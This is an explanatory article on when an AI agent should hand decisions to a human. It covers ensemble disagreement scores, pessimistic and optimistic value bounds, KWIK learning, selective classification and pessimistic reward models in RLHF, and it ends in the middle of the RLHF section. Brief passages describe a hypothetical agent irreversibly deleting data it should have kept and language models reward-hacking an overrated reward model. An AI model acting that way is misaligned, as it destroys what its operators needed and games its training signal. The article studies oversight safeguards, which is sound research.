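# Ensemble disagreement as a signal for deferring an agent's actions to a human

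## Ensembles, disagreement and deferral: the basic ideas

Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the answers that several models give to the same question. Machine learning uses it as a warning sign. If models that fit the same training data about equally well give different answers in a new case, the data did not determine the answer. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It can use ensemble disagreement to decide when to defer, which means handing the choice of an action to someone else, usually a human, before the action happens.

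The set of models is called an ensemble, and each model is a member. A disagreement score is a single number, computed from the members' outputs, that grows as those outputs differ more. When the score exceeds a threshold, the agent asks a human expert to decide. Some papers call this person a "mentor" or "demonstrator". Much of the mathematics predates today's agents. Three physicists proposed the central idea in 1992 as a way to choose training examples, and researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and AI alignment later used it to choose when to act.

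### The act-or-ask loop

For example, an agent clearing storage on a company's servers might find an old database snapshot, which is a saved copy of a database from one moment. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, here deleting the snapshot, and does not yet carry it out.
2. Each member judges the proposal separately. Five members estimate the value of the deletion on a scale where 0 means leaving the snapshot alone, positive numbers mean an improvement and negative numbers mean harm. Their estimates are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and −2.0.
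3. The program computes a disagreement score. The standard deviation of the five estimates is 1.12.
4. It compares the score with the threshold, say 0.5.
5. Below the threshold the agent acts. Above it, as here, the agent holds the action back, puts the case to the human expert and follows the answer. In systems that go on learning, the answer also becomes a new training example.

An agent that used only the mean of the five estimates, 0.24, would delete the snapshot, since 0.24 is better than 0. The median (0.8) and a majority vote (four to one) favour deletion even more clearly. All three methods hide the fifth estimate, whereas the standard deviation is large because of it. The fifth member may have detected a sign that the snapshot is the only surviving copy of some records, or it may be wrong. The score doesn't show which, but a person can find out by checking whether another copy exists.

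If another copy exists, the question was a false alarm and took a few minutes of the expert's time. A missed warning is worse. This happens when all five members approve deleting the only copy, so the score stays near zero and nobody finds out until the records are gone.

The agent has to ask before it deletes the snapshot, while the answer can still change what happens. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, describes their mistakes as coming "early, confidently, and irreversibly". Each step builds on the agent's own earlier outputs, so a wrong reading at step three carries over into everything after it. A confidence score attached to the final result therefore comes too late, and the survey calls for an estimate that is available while the task is still running. When an action is reversible, such as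 moving the snapshot to an archive for thirty days, a person can object afterwards, so a designer can save the questions for steps that nobody can undo.

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes deferring from abstaining. A model that abstains only withholds its output, so a storage agent that abstained would leave the disk full. A model that defers passes the case to a human, whose decision then counts as the system's own. The paper's formal version of deferral scores the model and the human together, and it can include a penalty for asking the expert that applies whether or not the answer is correct. The paper also describes the expert as a black box that may be inconsistent and that the designer cannot retrain, so deferring improves a decision only where the expert is the better judge.

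### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, and it remains even for someone who knows exactly how the outcomes arise. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish the two by whether they can be reduced. More data or better information reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited, biased or incomplete training data.

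Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in the storage example. The agent does not know whether a second copy of the snapshot exists, but an operator can check and tell it, so this uncertainty is epistemic. Now suppose everyone knows that restoring a backup fails at random one time in a hundred. The operator knows no more than the agent about whether the next restore will fail, and can only judge whether the risk is acceptable. That judgment may still be worth asking for when the loss would be large, but the reason for asking is then the size of the risk, which the agent can estimate from a single good model without an ensemble.

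Disagreement is appealing as a signal because it should respond only to epistemic uncertainty. If all members assign an outcome the same one-in-a-hundred chance, the disagreement score is zero, however uncertain the outcome is. If they assign different chances, at least some of those estimates are wrong. Using disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty assumes that the spread of the predictions reflects what the members have not learned.

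Ruggieri and Pugnana further divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about the right structure for the model and uncertainty about the values of its parameters. Five copies of one network design trained on the same dataset differ only in their parameters, so their disagreement reflects parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty. For agents, unreliable tools and changing surroundings add uncertainty from outside the model, which Lin and colleagues argue cannot be estimated by introspection on the model.

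### Where the members come from

In theory, the members of an ensemble should be a fair sample of the plausible set, which is all the models that fit the evidence well enough to take seriously. A program can list that set for a small problem, but not for a neural network with millions of parameters. Designers instead train a handful of networks and hope that they differ where the evidence is thin.

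The standard method is the deep ensemble, described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains several networks independently, five by default, and averages their predicted probabilities. Every network trains on the whole training set, but each starts from different random parameters and receives the examples in a different order. An older technique, the bootstrap, trains each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. In the paper's experiments, bootstrapping made performance worse, and random starting parameters with shuffling were enough. The ensembles also gave higher uncertainty on inputs from a dataset unlike the training data, as deferral requires.

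Some alternatives need more computation than others. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists committees of distinct models alongside dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each run and treats the runs as members. Whatever the method, ordinary training does nothing to keep the members different. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that the differences in a standard deep ensemble come entirely from the random start, the noise from training on small batches, and the number of separate solutions that training can reach. Two networks can have quite different parameters and still compute the same function, which gives a false impression of variety. They add that variety becomes harder to maintain as networks grow, and they propose a training term that pushes members away from each other.

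### Formulas for disagreement

Some members propose actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. The natural score for them is the variance, which Manchingal also names as the common measure for deep ensembles. Write M for the number of members, aₘ for the action that member m proposes and ā for the mean of all the proposals:

variance = (1/M) Σₘ (aₘ − ā)²

For a robot arm with several joints, a designer can compute the variance for each joint and average the results. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The same formula works for estimated values. In the snapshot case, the variance is 1.26 and the standard deviation is 1.12.

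Members that choose among a few options cast votes, and the score is the share of dissenting votes:

dissent = 1 − (votes for the most common answer) / M

*Active Learning for Argument Strength Estimation* (2021) gives this formula under its older name, the variation ratio, and applies it to repeated runs of one network. With two options, the ratio ranges from 0, when all votes agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The snapshot scores 0.2.

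Counting votes doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose the same agent proposes to rename a log file, and its ensemble members value that action at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The dissent is 0.4, twice the figure for the snapshot, but the standard deviation is about 0.1, less than a tenth of the snapshot's. An agent that used votes to decide when to defer would ask a human about the file name before it asked about the database.

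A third score takes the largest difference between any two members, where vᵢ and vⱼ are their estimates:

range = max |vᵢ − vⱼ|

For the snapshot, the range is 0.9 − (−2.0) = 2.9. The range suits cases in which one member's disagreement should be enough to stop the agent, because adding members does not dilute that disagreement. If nineteen members gave 0.8 and a twentieth gave −2.0, the standard deviation would fall to 0.61, but the range would still be 2.8. However, a single badly trained member can trigger a question to the human every time. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) also uses distances between pairs of members, but averages them over the whole committee, giving more weight to members that deserve more trust.

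The fourth score applies when members give probabilities. It relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possible outcomes c:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin has 1 bit. Writing p̄ for the average of the members' probabilities, the score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy:

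score = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose two members estimate the chance that a deletion is harmless, one at 90 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each estimate on its own is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both members instead estimate 50 per cent, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each estimate, and the score is 0.

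| Members' predictions | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

An agent that looked only at the averaged prediction could not tell the first row from the second. The subtraction removes the doubt that every member shares and keeps the doubt about which member is right. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a study of automatic galaxy classification, explains that the score is high only when the models are individually confident and contradict one another. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) confirms that repeated 50/50 outputs yield the lowest possible value. It loosely describes the model as very confident then, though each member is confident only that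 the two outcomes are equally likely.

This score goes by several names. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) derives it as the mutual information between the unknown outcome and the model's parameters, or how much learning the outcome would reveal about which parameters are correct. The paper calls it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, commonly abbreviated BALD. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) equates it with a measure from the non-Bayesian literature on committees, the average divergence of each member's prediction from the pooled prediction.

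Variance splits in the same way. In a deep ensemble for numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² of its own, the second being the noise it expects around its prediction. From the formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give for the pooled prediction, it follows that

total variance = (average of the σₘ²) + (variance of the μₘ)

The first term is the members' estimate of chance and the second is their disagreement. Many practitioners skip the first and use only the variance of point predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on a toy curve with 20 noisy data points and found it inferior to using networks that also learn the noise. They wanted a good estimate of the total uncertainty, which needs both terms. An agent deciding whether to ask a human has a reason to look at disagreement alone, but the toy test doesn't show how well that works.

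The scores are on different scales. The snapshot has a standard deviation of 1.12, a dissent of 0.2 and a range of 2.9, so a threshold chosen for one score is meaningless for another. Manchingal makes a similar complaint about uncertainty research in general, that different families of models are hard to compare systematically because they come with different measures.

### Proposing an action and predicting its result

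The formulas work on any outputs, but what a high score means depends on what those outputs represent. Some ensembles consist of policies, which are models that each propose an action. In others, the members predict what an action will lead to, or how good the result will be, as in the snapshot example.

Policies can disagree even when all their proposals are acceptable. Suppose a robot learned to steer around a post from human drivers, some of whom passed on the left and others on the right. One ensemble member might propose steering ten degrees left and another ten degrees right. Both proposals are safe despite the large variance, but their average, straight ahead, would hit the post. In the storage case, one policy might propose deleting the snapshot, a second compressing it and a third moving it to a cheaper disk. Their disagreement would then reflect a choice among acceptable options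 more than a lack of knowledge.

Policies can also agree on an action while models that estimate its consequences disagree. For example, five policies trained on records of routine clean-ups might all propose deletion because the people in those records chose it, even though the consequence models differ sharply about what deleting this snapshot would do.

Ensemble members that forecast outcomes can disagree about details that don't affect the decision, such as whether the deletion will free 40 or 60 gigabytes. Members that forecast values leave out such details, but they mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about priorities. One member may rate the deletion at −2.0 because it assigns a high probability to losing a record, while another may rate it at 0.8 because it gives lost records little weight. Looking up the facts would settle how likely the loss is, but only the operator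 can say how much it matters. Values are still the most direct thing to compare when deciding whether to act, because a difference in values means that the choice itself is in doubt. Some designs keep only two value models, the most pessimistic and the most optimistic that the evidence allows.

### From query by committee to inductive ambiguity

The use of disagreement as a signal to ask goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which studies how to learn a yes-or-no rule from as few labelled examples as possible. The method trains an even number of "students" on the same data and looks for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. A teacher labels that input, then the method retrains the students and repeats the process.

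*Query by Committee* uses the game of high-low to explain why it helps to ask about the cases on which a committee of models disagrees. The teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names a number and hears whether it is too high or too low. If the learner guesses at random, most guesses soon fall outside the interval that remains possible and give no information, so the average error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of guesses. Guessing the middle of the interval halves it each time, which yields exactly one bit of information per guess. In realistic problems nobody can calculate the middle of the set of plausible hypotheses, but a question that splits the committee evenly approximates it. Freund, Seung and colleagues later proved, in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, that two members are enough for the error to fall exponentially,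 as long as the information gained per question stays above some fixed positive amount.

Query by committee differs from deferral in that its learner looks for the most contested cases, whereas an agent has to take cases as they come. It also favors even splits, so it ranks a four-to-one vote lower, though a single dissent may be reason enough to defer an irreversible deletion. Finally, the theory assumes that the teacher never errs and that the committee members can represent the correct rule perfectly. Under those conditions chance plays no part, so all disagreement is epistemic.

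*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned the idea into a rule about when to answer. For each input, a learner in the paper's KWIK framework must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", in which case it then sees the correct output. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of "I don't know" replies must be bounded. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it survives a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data. This matters for agents because their own actions affect what they meet next.

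The simplest KWIK algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses and makes a prediction only when all the remaining ones agree. Otherwise it asks for the correct answer, which eliminates at least one of them. If the list is finite and the answers are noise-free, the number of questions is at most the length of the list minus one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The task is to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With ten patrons, memorizing the result for every possible group could take 1,024 questions. The algorithm needs at most 89, because there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker.

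Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to ask many questions. For rules of the form "yes only if these conditions all hold", with n conditions to choose from, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes while learning the rule. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows exponentially with n. The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that the true model is among those the learner considers. If it is not, the remaining hypotheses can all make the same wrong prediction.

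Li and colleagues were concerned more with exploration than with supervision. In their navigation example, the agent does not know the cost of one stretch of road, so it provisionally assumes that the stretch is free and drives there to find out. A storage agent cannot learn by trial whether a snapshot is the last copy, so when its remaining hypotheses differ, it has to ask a human instead of experimenting.

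Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made that step an explicit research problem called "inductive ambiguity identification". They wanted a system that detects when its training data do not determine the right answer and consults the user only when necessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked, listed the problem under "increasing safety by reducing autonomy" in its announcement, *New paper* (2016).

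Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about a neural network that the US army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. Researchers then saw that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects that it has no examples of Soviet tanks under cloud and requests clarification. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would request clarification when shown an American tank in sunshine, because the two hypotheses would give different answers. Five networks that had all learned to recognize brightness would not, because they would all label the tank Soviet.

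The same paper describes the shortcomings of the methods then available. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes of hypotheses, which did not include neural networks. Most of active learning, the field that grew out of work like query by committee, assumed either very simple hypotheses or new cases drawn from the same distribution as the old, and the second assumption fails when an opponent starts disguising his tanks. Methods that guarantee a correct answer 95 per cent of the time were also inadequate, because the paper concerns settings in which a single error could be highly undesirable. As an alternative to representing ambiguity through disagreement among hypotheses, the paper suggests that a system might hold one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. The full distribution is too large to compute, so a workable approximation would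 have to replace it.

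## Comparing a pessimistic model with an optimistic one

A disagreement score measures how far apart the members of an ensemble are, but not whether their differences affect the agent's choice. An action's pessimistic and optimistic values, the lowest and highest that the evidence allows, are enough to determine that. Asking a human can change the decision only if the gap between these values contains the point at which acting becomes better than not acting.

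### The three-way rule

In the snapshot example that point is 0, the value of leaving the snapshot alone. Write P(a) for the pessimistic value of action a and O(a) for its optimistic value, and let "approve" mean that a model values the action above 0. The rule is then:

- If P(a) > 0, both models approve, and the agent acts.
- If O(a) < 0, both models reject the action, and the agent drops it.
- Otherwise the two values lie on opposite sides of 0, and the agent asks the human expert.

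Some invented values show how this differs from a threshold on the gap.

| Proposed action | P(a) | O(a) | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old snapshot | −2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | ask |
| Empty a cache of temporary files | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | act |
| Delete the live customer database | −9.0 | −1.0 | 8.0 | drop |
| Rename a log file | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | ask |

Emptying the cache has a wider gap than deleting the snapshot because nobody knows how much space it will free. But even its pessimistic value is positive, so finding out would not change what the agent should do. The database has the widest gap, but even its optimistic value is negative, so asking would not change the decision there either. An agent that asked the expert whenever the gap exceeded 1 would ask about three of these proposals, and only the question about the snapshot would be useful.

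The log file example shows a weakness in the rule, because the agent asks about a file name even though neither choice can lead to a large loss. A designer can fix this by having the agent ask only when its possible loss without asking is greater than the loss from interrupting the expert. If the agent acts without asking, it loses at most −P(a). If it drops the action, it forgoes at most O(a). By taking the choice with the smaller worst case, the agent limits its loss to the smaller of these two numbers, which is 0.9 for the snapshot and 0.1 for the log file. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.2, the agent asks only about the snapshot.

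The pessimistic value alone determines whether the agent may act. The optimistic value then separates the remaining proposals that are worth a person's time from those that no plausible model supports. Overestimating the pessimistic value is therefore more serious, because it can lead to a missed warning and an irreversible loss, while overestimating the optimistic value only leads to a needless question.

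When an agent chooses between two actions, it should bound the difference between their values instead of comparing the range of values for each action. Suppose archiving a snapshot is worth 1 and compressing it is worth 0 under one plausible model, while the values are 5 and 4 under another. The ranges 1 to 5 and 0 to 4 overlap, which seems to suggest doubt about which action is better, but archiving is worth exactly 1 more under both models.

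### Taking the extremes of a set of models

The simplest way to get a pessimistic and an optimistic value is to take the lowest and highest estimates from an ordinary ensemble. For the snapshot these are −2.0 and 0.9, and the gap between them equals the range score. If a program can list the whole plausible set, as the KWIK algorithm did with the ninety pairs of bar patrons, the extremes are exact. A positive pessimistic value then means that every plausible model gives the action a positive value, including the true model if realizability holds.

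A small ensemble of trained networks may not include the most pessimistic or most optimistic plausible model, because its members are only a sample. Suppose that 2 per cent of the plausible models would give a deletion a negative value. Five members drawn at random would all miss that possibility about 90 per cent of the time, and fifty members would still miss it 36 per cent of the time. Adding members can increase but never reduce the number of actions the agent asks about, so a larger ensemble is safer but takes more of the expert's time.

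### Training models towards the extremes

Instead of hoping that some member lands on a low value, a designer can train a model to reach it. Let V_m(a) be the value that model m gives to action a, and let L(m) be the model's loss, meaning its error on the recorded data, possibly with a penalty for complexity. If L* is the loss of the best-fitting model and ε is a fixed allowance, then

P(a) = min V_m(a) over all models with L(m) ≤ L* + ε

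O(a) = max V_m(a) over all models with L(m) ≤ L* + ε

The pessimistic model is adversarial: it produces the worst account of the action that the record still permits. The limit on its loss rules out predictions of disaster that contradict the record.

Training a pessimistic and an optimistic model has an advantage over random training when the agent's record doesn't cover the case at hand. Suppose the record contains thousands of deleted snapshots, all old and none tagged "legal", and the agent is now considering deleting an old snapshot that has the tag. The record is equally consistent with a rule that all old snapshots may be deleted and a rule that tagged snapshots must be kept. Five members trained in the ordinary way may all value the deletion at around 0.8. Their random starting parameters may make them react to the tag in slightly different ways, but nothing in their training drives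 any of them to a negative value. The pessimistic model is trained to find low values that still fit the record, so it learns to treat the tag as a prohibition. The optimistic model still values the deletion at about 0.9, and because the two disagree, the agent asks a human. Someone who knows that the tag marks evidence in a lawsuit can answer in seconds.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, developed the same kind of search for classifiers. An adversarial model, in their sense, explains the training data as well as a reference model does but predicts something else for the new input. They compare it to a defence lawyer who presents a second, equally plausible account of the events, which leaves the judges unsure. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty about a reference model w at input x is

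∫ KL( p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, w̃) ) · p(w̃ | D) dw̃

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each alternative model w̃, the formula multiplies the difference in its prediction by its plausibility given the data D, and adds up the results. Deep ensembles and dropout look only for plausible models and ignore the first factor, so they can miss the alternatives for which the product is large.

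Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to the way networks learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with the input features that correlate most strongly with the right answer, and these lead the network to one broad region of solutions. In the snapshot record, age would be such a feature. In the paper's illustration, neither a deep ensemble nor dropout produced a model that assigned a particular test point to one of the possible classes, even though such a model would have fitted the training data well. The researchers report that their search estimated epistemic uncertainty better than earlier methods on image tasks. Their measure still weights each alternative by its plausibility, whereas the gap gives full weight to the most extreme model within the loss limit. The gap is therefore more cautious and will raise more false alarms.

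A strict loss limit is awkward to enforce in a large network, so in practice designers add a bias to the training objective. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, do this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They choose the reward model r that minimizes

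ℓ(r, D) − s · α · J*(r)

Here ℓ(r, D) measures how poorly r fits the recorded preferences, J*(r) is the value that the best policy would reach if r were correct, and α sets the strength of the bias. The formula gives an optimistic reward model when s = +1 and a pessimistic one when s = −1. Mei and colleagues use the optimistic version when the system can still collect new preferences, since optimism leads it to try answers on which it has little data, and the pessimistic version when the data are fixed. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, presents the same method. Neither work fits both versions and compares them. To use the formula for deferral, a designer would have to make that comparison and replace J*(r), which concerns the best policy overall, with the value of the one action under review.

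The formula needs a fixed reference point. Recorded preferences determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every answer's reward leaves the fit unchanged. Without a reference point, an optimistic model could raise its values without limit, and the gap between the two models would be meaningless. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward under a fixed reference policy to be zero. In the storage example, setting the value of leaving the snapshot alone to 0 does the same.

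### The exact rule for classifiers

For models that only answer yes or no, the search for a dissenting model has an exact solution. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) applies the rule of the simplest KWIK algorithm to a fixed set of training examples. The program answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree and abstains otherwise. Given realizability, it never makes a mistake, because the true hypothesis is one of those that agreed. The paper also proves that no other error-free method can answer more cases. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that the same rule appears in active learning.

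The program doesn't have to list the hypotheses. It tries each label for the new case in turn, checking whether some hypothesis fits both the training data and the newly labelled case. If both labels fit, it abstains. For linear classifiers, which divide the cases with a straight boundary, this takes two quick tests of whether such a boundary exists. The tagged snapshot fits the record both as "may go" and as "must stay", so the program would abstain, and a deferring agent would ask a human.

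With a finite number |F| of hypotheses and m training examples, the share of cases that the program declines is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

(|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m

Ten times as much data therefore cuts this bound to a tenth. No such bound holds in general for infinitely many hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any error-free method for linear classifiers must abstain on every input. They also prove that linear classifiers can answer a guaranteed share of cases when the data come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) avoids the problem by not requiring unanimity. Its method trains a single reasonably accurate classifier and uses that classifier's mistakes to learn when to abstain.

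Real records contain errors, so often no hypothesis fits them perfectly. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) extended the rule to such records by keeping every hypothesis whose training error is within a margin of the lowest. When the program answers only if all of these hypotheses agree, its answers can still be wrong, but with high probability it does as well on those cases as the best hypothesis in the class. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) reports that a later version of the algorithm does not need an assumption about noise that the first proofs relied on.

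The margin that the proof requires is

4 √( 2 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m )

where d measures how flexible the hypotheses are and e is the base of natural logarithms. A linear classifier with nine inputs has d = 10. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin comes to about 1.48. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so every hypothesis qualifies as plausible and the program abstains on everything. Even with 100,000 examples the margin is 0.19, which admits hypotheses that make 19 percentage points more errors than the best one.

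El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore ranked cases in their experiments by a "disbelief index" instead of using the fixed margin. The index measures how much worse a model fits the training data when it is forced to give the new case the opposite label. If the fit is hardly worse, the data do not settle the case, and the program should abstain. To force the label, they added the case to the training set with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. They repeated this on eleven random resamples of the data and took the median.

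The disbelief index was tested with linear classifiers on six medical datasets, each with 100 training cases and 200 test cases, against the usual practice of abstaining near the classifier's boundary. The index gave fewer errors on five datasets and tied on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the usual method never brought the error rate below 8 per cent, however many cases it declined, while the index brought it steadily down to zero. The result supports deliberately searching for a dissenting model. However, the models were tiny, and the comparison was with the confidence of a single classifier, so it doesn't show that such a search beats an ensemble. The method was also much slower, because it retrains a model for each case.

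### Confidence bounds on value

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually derive optimistic and pessimistic values from statistics. For outcomes scored from 0 to 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average, with at least 95 per cent probability, within

√( ln 40 / (2n) )

of the average of n independent observations. The lower end of that interval serves as the pessimistic value and the upper end as the optimistic one.

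Suppose that deleting a certain kind of snapshot is worthwhile only if at least 80 per cent of such deletions turn out well, and that 90 per cent of past ones did. After 20 deletions, the interval for the success rate runs from 0.60 to 1, so the agent asks a human. After 200 deletions with the same success rate, the lower end is just above 0.80 and the agent can act.

Whether the agent asks before deleting a tagged snapshot depends on which snapshots it counts as the same kind. If it counts tagged snapshots separately, it has no observations of them, the interval covers everything from 0 to 1, and the agent asks. If it counts all old snapshots together, it has thousands of observations and a very narrow interval, and it deletes the tagged snapshot. A confidence bound can reveal a lack of experience only in categories that the designer distinguished. Neural networks have no such categories.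 Mei and colleagues call it extremely difficult to construct confidence intervals for neural networks, so they bias the fit instead.

Reinforcement learning usually uses the upper bound to encourage exploration and the lower bound to avoid risks when the data is fixed. Some algorithms maintain both. Du and Chen (2022), in *Branching Reinforcement Learning*, describe one by Zanette and Brunskill that combines optimistic and pessimistic value functions to reduce the reward lost while the agent learns, but it does not involve a human.

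### One formula with two branches

Training extra models for every proposal is expensive. A cheaper method is to reweight the estimates of an existing ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward r as uncertain and replace it with one of two effective values:

optimistic value = b log E[exp(r/b)]

pessimistic value = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

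E is the average over the members, log is the natural logarithm, and b is a positive number that sets how cautious the result is. The pessimistic branch gives the lowest total that an adversary could achieve by shifting weight among the members. The total is the average reward under the new weights plus a penalty of b times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones.

With b = 1, the five snapshot estimates give a value of −0.61 on the pessimistic branch and +0.59 on the optimistic branch. Because the two values have opposite signs, the agent asks the human. The adversary does best by raising the fifth member's weight from 20 to 80 per cent.

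| b | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.84 | 0.80 | ask |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.69 | ask |
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.59 | ask |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 | act |

As b shrinks, the two values approach the lowest and highest estimates, −2.0 and 0.9. As b grows, both approach the mean of 0.24, and the dissenting member no longer has any effect. At some value above b = 3, the agent deletes the snapshot without asking, so choosing b matters as much as choosing a threshold does for an ordinary score.

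If the estimates are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formulas reduce to μ + σ²/(2b) and μ − σ²/(2b). The gap between them is σ²/b, which is only a rescaled variance. The pair also takes the mean into account, because the agent asks a human only if μ lies within σ²/(2b) of 0.

Hahami and colleagues recommend this shortened version for small ensembles because a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 per cent, so finer details of the distribution are not worth computing. They also warn that with a small b the shortened version can fall below the lowest member's estimate, to a value that no weighting of the members could produce. The optimistic value can also be too high. In the snapshot, it is 1.03 with their variance formula and b = 1, although the highest member's estimate is 0.9.

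Both branches only reweight estimates the ensemble already contains. If all five members assign the tagged snapshot a value of about 0.8, both branches return about 0.8 for every b, and the agent deletes it. Finding the rule about tags requires a method that creates new models for the case. In a purely theoretical paper, Hahami and colleagues propose the pessimistic branch as a reward for training language models. They do not compare the two branches to decide when to ask a human.

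### When the pessimistic model rejects everything

The loss limit ε largely determines how useful a trained pair is. If the limit is too tight, the two models make nearly the same predictions and the agent rarely asks a person. If it is too loose, some model within the limit predicts a bad outcome for every action, so an agent guided only by the pessimistic model stops acting. Under the three-way rule, the agent instead asks about every action for which the optimistic model predicts an acceptable outcome. A person can then let the task continue, but the agent saves that person no labour.

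More data can help because the pessimistic model has to fit each recorded deletion that went well, so it gradually comes to rate familiar actions as safe. In theory this can help a lot, since an idealized pessimistic agent with a human mentor provably comes to perform at least as well as the mentor.

A fixed loss limit weakens the remedy for rare cases, though. Suppose the record holds 10,000 deletions and the limit lets the pessimistic model misjudge 1 per cent more of them than the best model does, which is 100 cases. If the expert approves fifty deletions of tagged snapshots and the agent adds them to the record, the model can misjudge all fifty and stay within the limit, so it can keep rejecting such deletions. The designer would need more than a hundred such cases, or would have to give the expert's answers extra weight, as the disbelief index does with its forced label. Even then, a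 narrower rule may survive, such as "tagged snapshots from the finance department must stay". A penalty for complexity makes narrow rules harder to maintain and allows a tighter limit, but it can also exclude real prohibitions, which are often narrow.

A designer can also restrict pessimism to selected questions. The agent could assume the worst about whether a deletion destroys the last copy of a record, but use its best estimate of how much space the deletion frees. This would remove most of the false alarms about trivial matters. It works well for dangers that the designer can name in advance and illustrate with examples, but it can miss others. If the designer selected only the question about last copies, and a second copy of the snapshot with the legal tag exists, the agent would delete evidence that a court had ordered the company to keep.

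Excessive pessimism can cause harm by keeping an agent from acting. For example, if a disk will be full by midnight and the company's website will then stop working, an agent that waits for a human who doesn't answer until morning lets the site go down. The two models therefore have to bound the difference in outcome between acting and waiting, including any harm that occurs before the human answers.

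### Experiments with pessimistic reward models

Researchers have tested pessimistic reward models directly in RLHF. A language model trained hard against a reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the penalty unnecessary by training a pessimistic reward model instead.

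Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. In each round, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, 64 in the main setting, and the program picks the one with the highest reward. Training then lowers the reward of that answer relative to an answer from a reference model, while a second term keeps the reward model accurate on the recorded human preferences. As a result, answers lose reward when their high reward has little support in the data. They prove that the resulting policy performs comparably to any policy of the same type that the data cover well, if the true reward is among those the reward model can represent.

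PET was tested on summarizing online posts, using a one-billion-parameter language model. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a human. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

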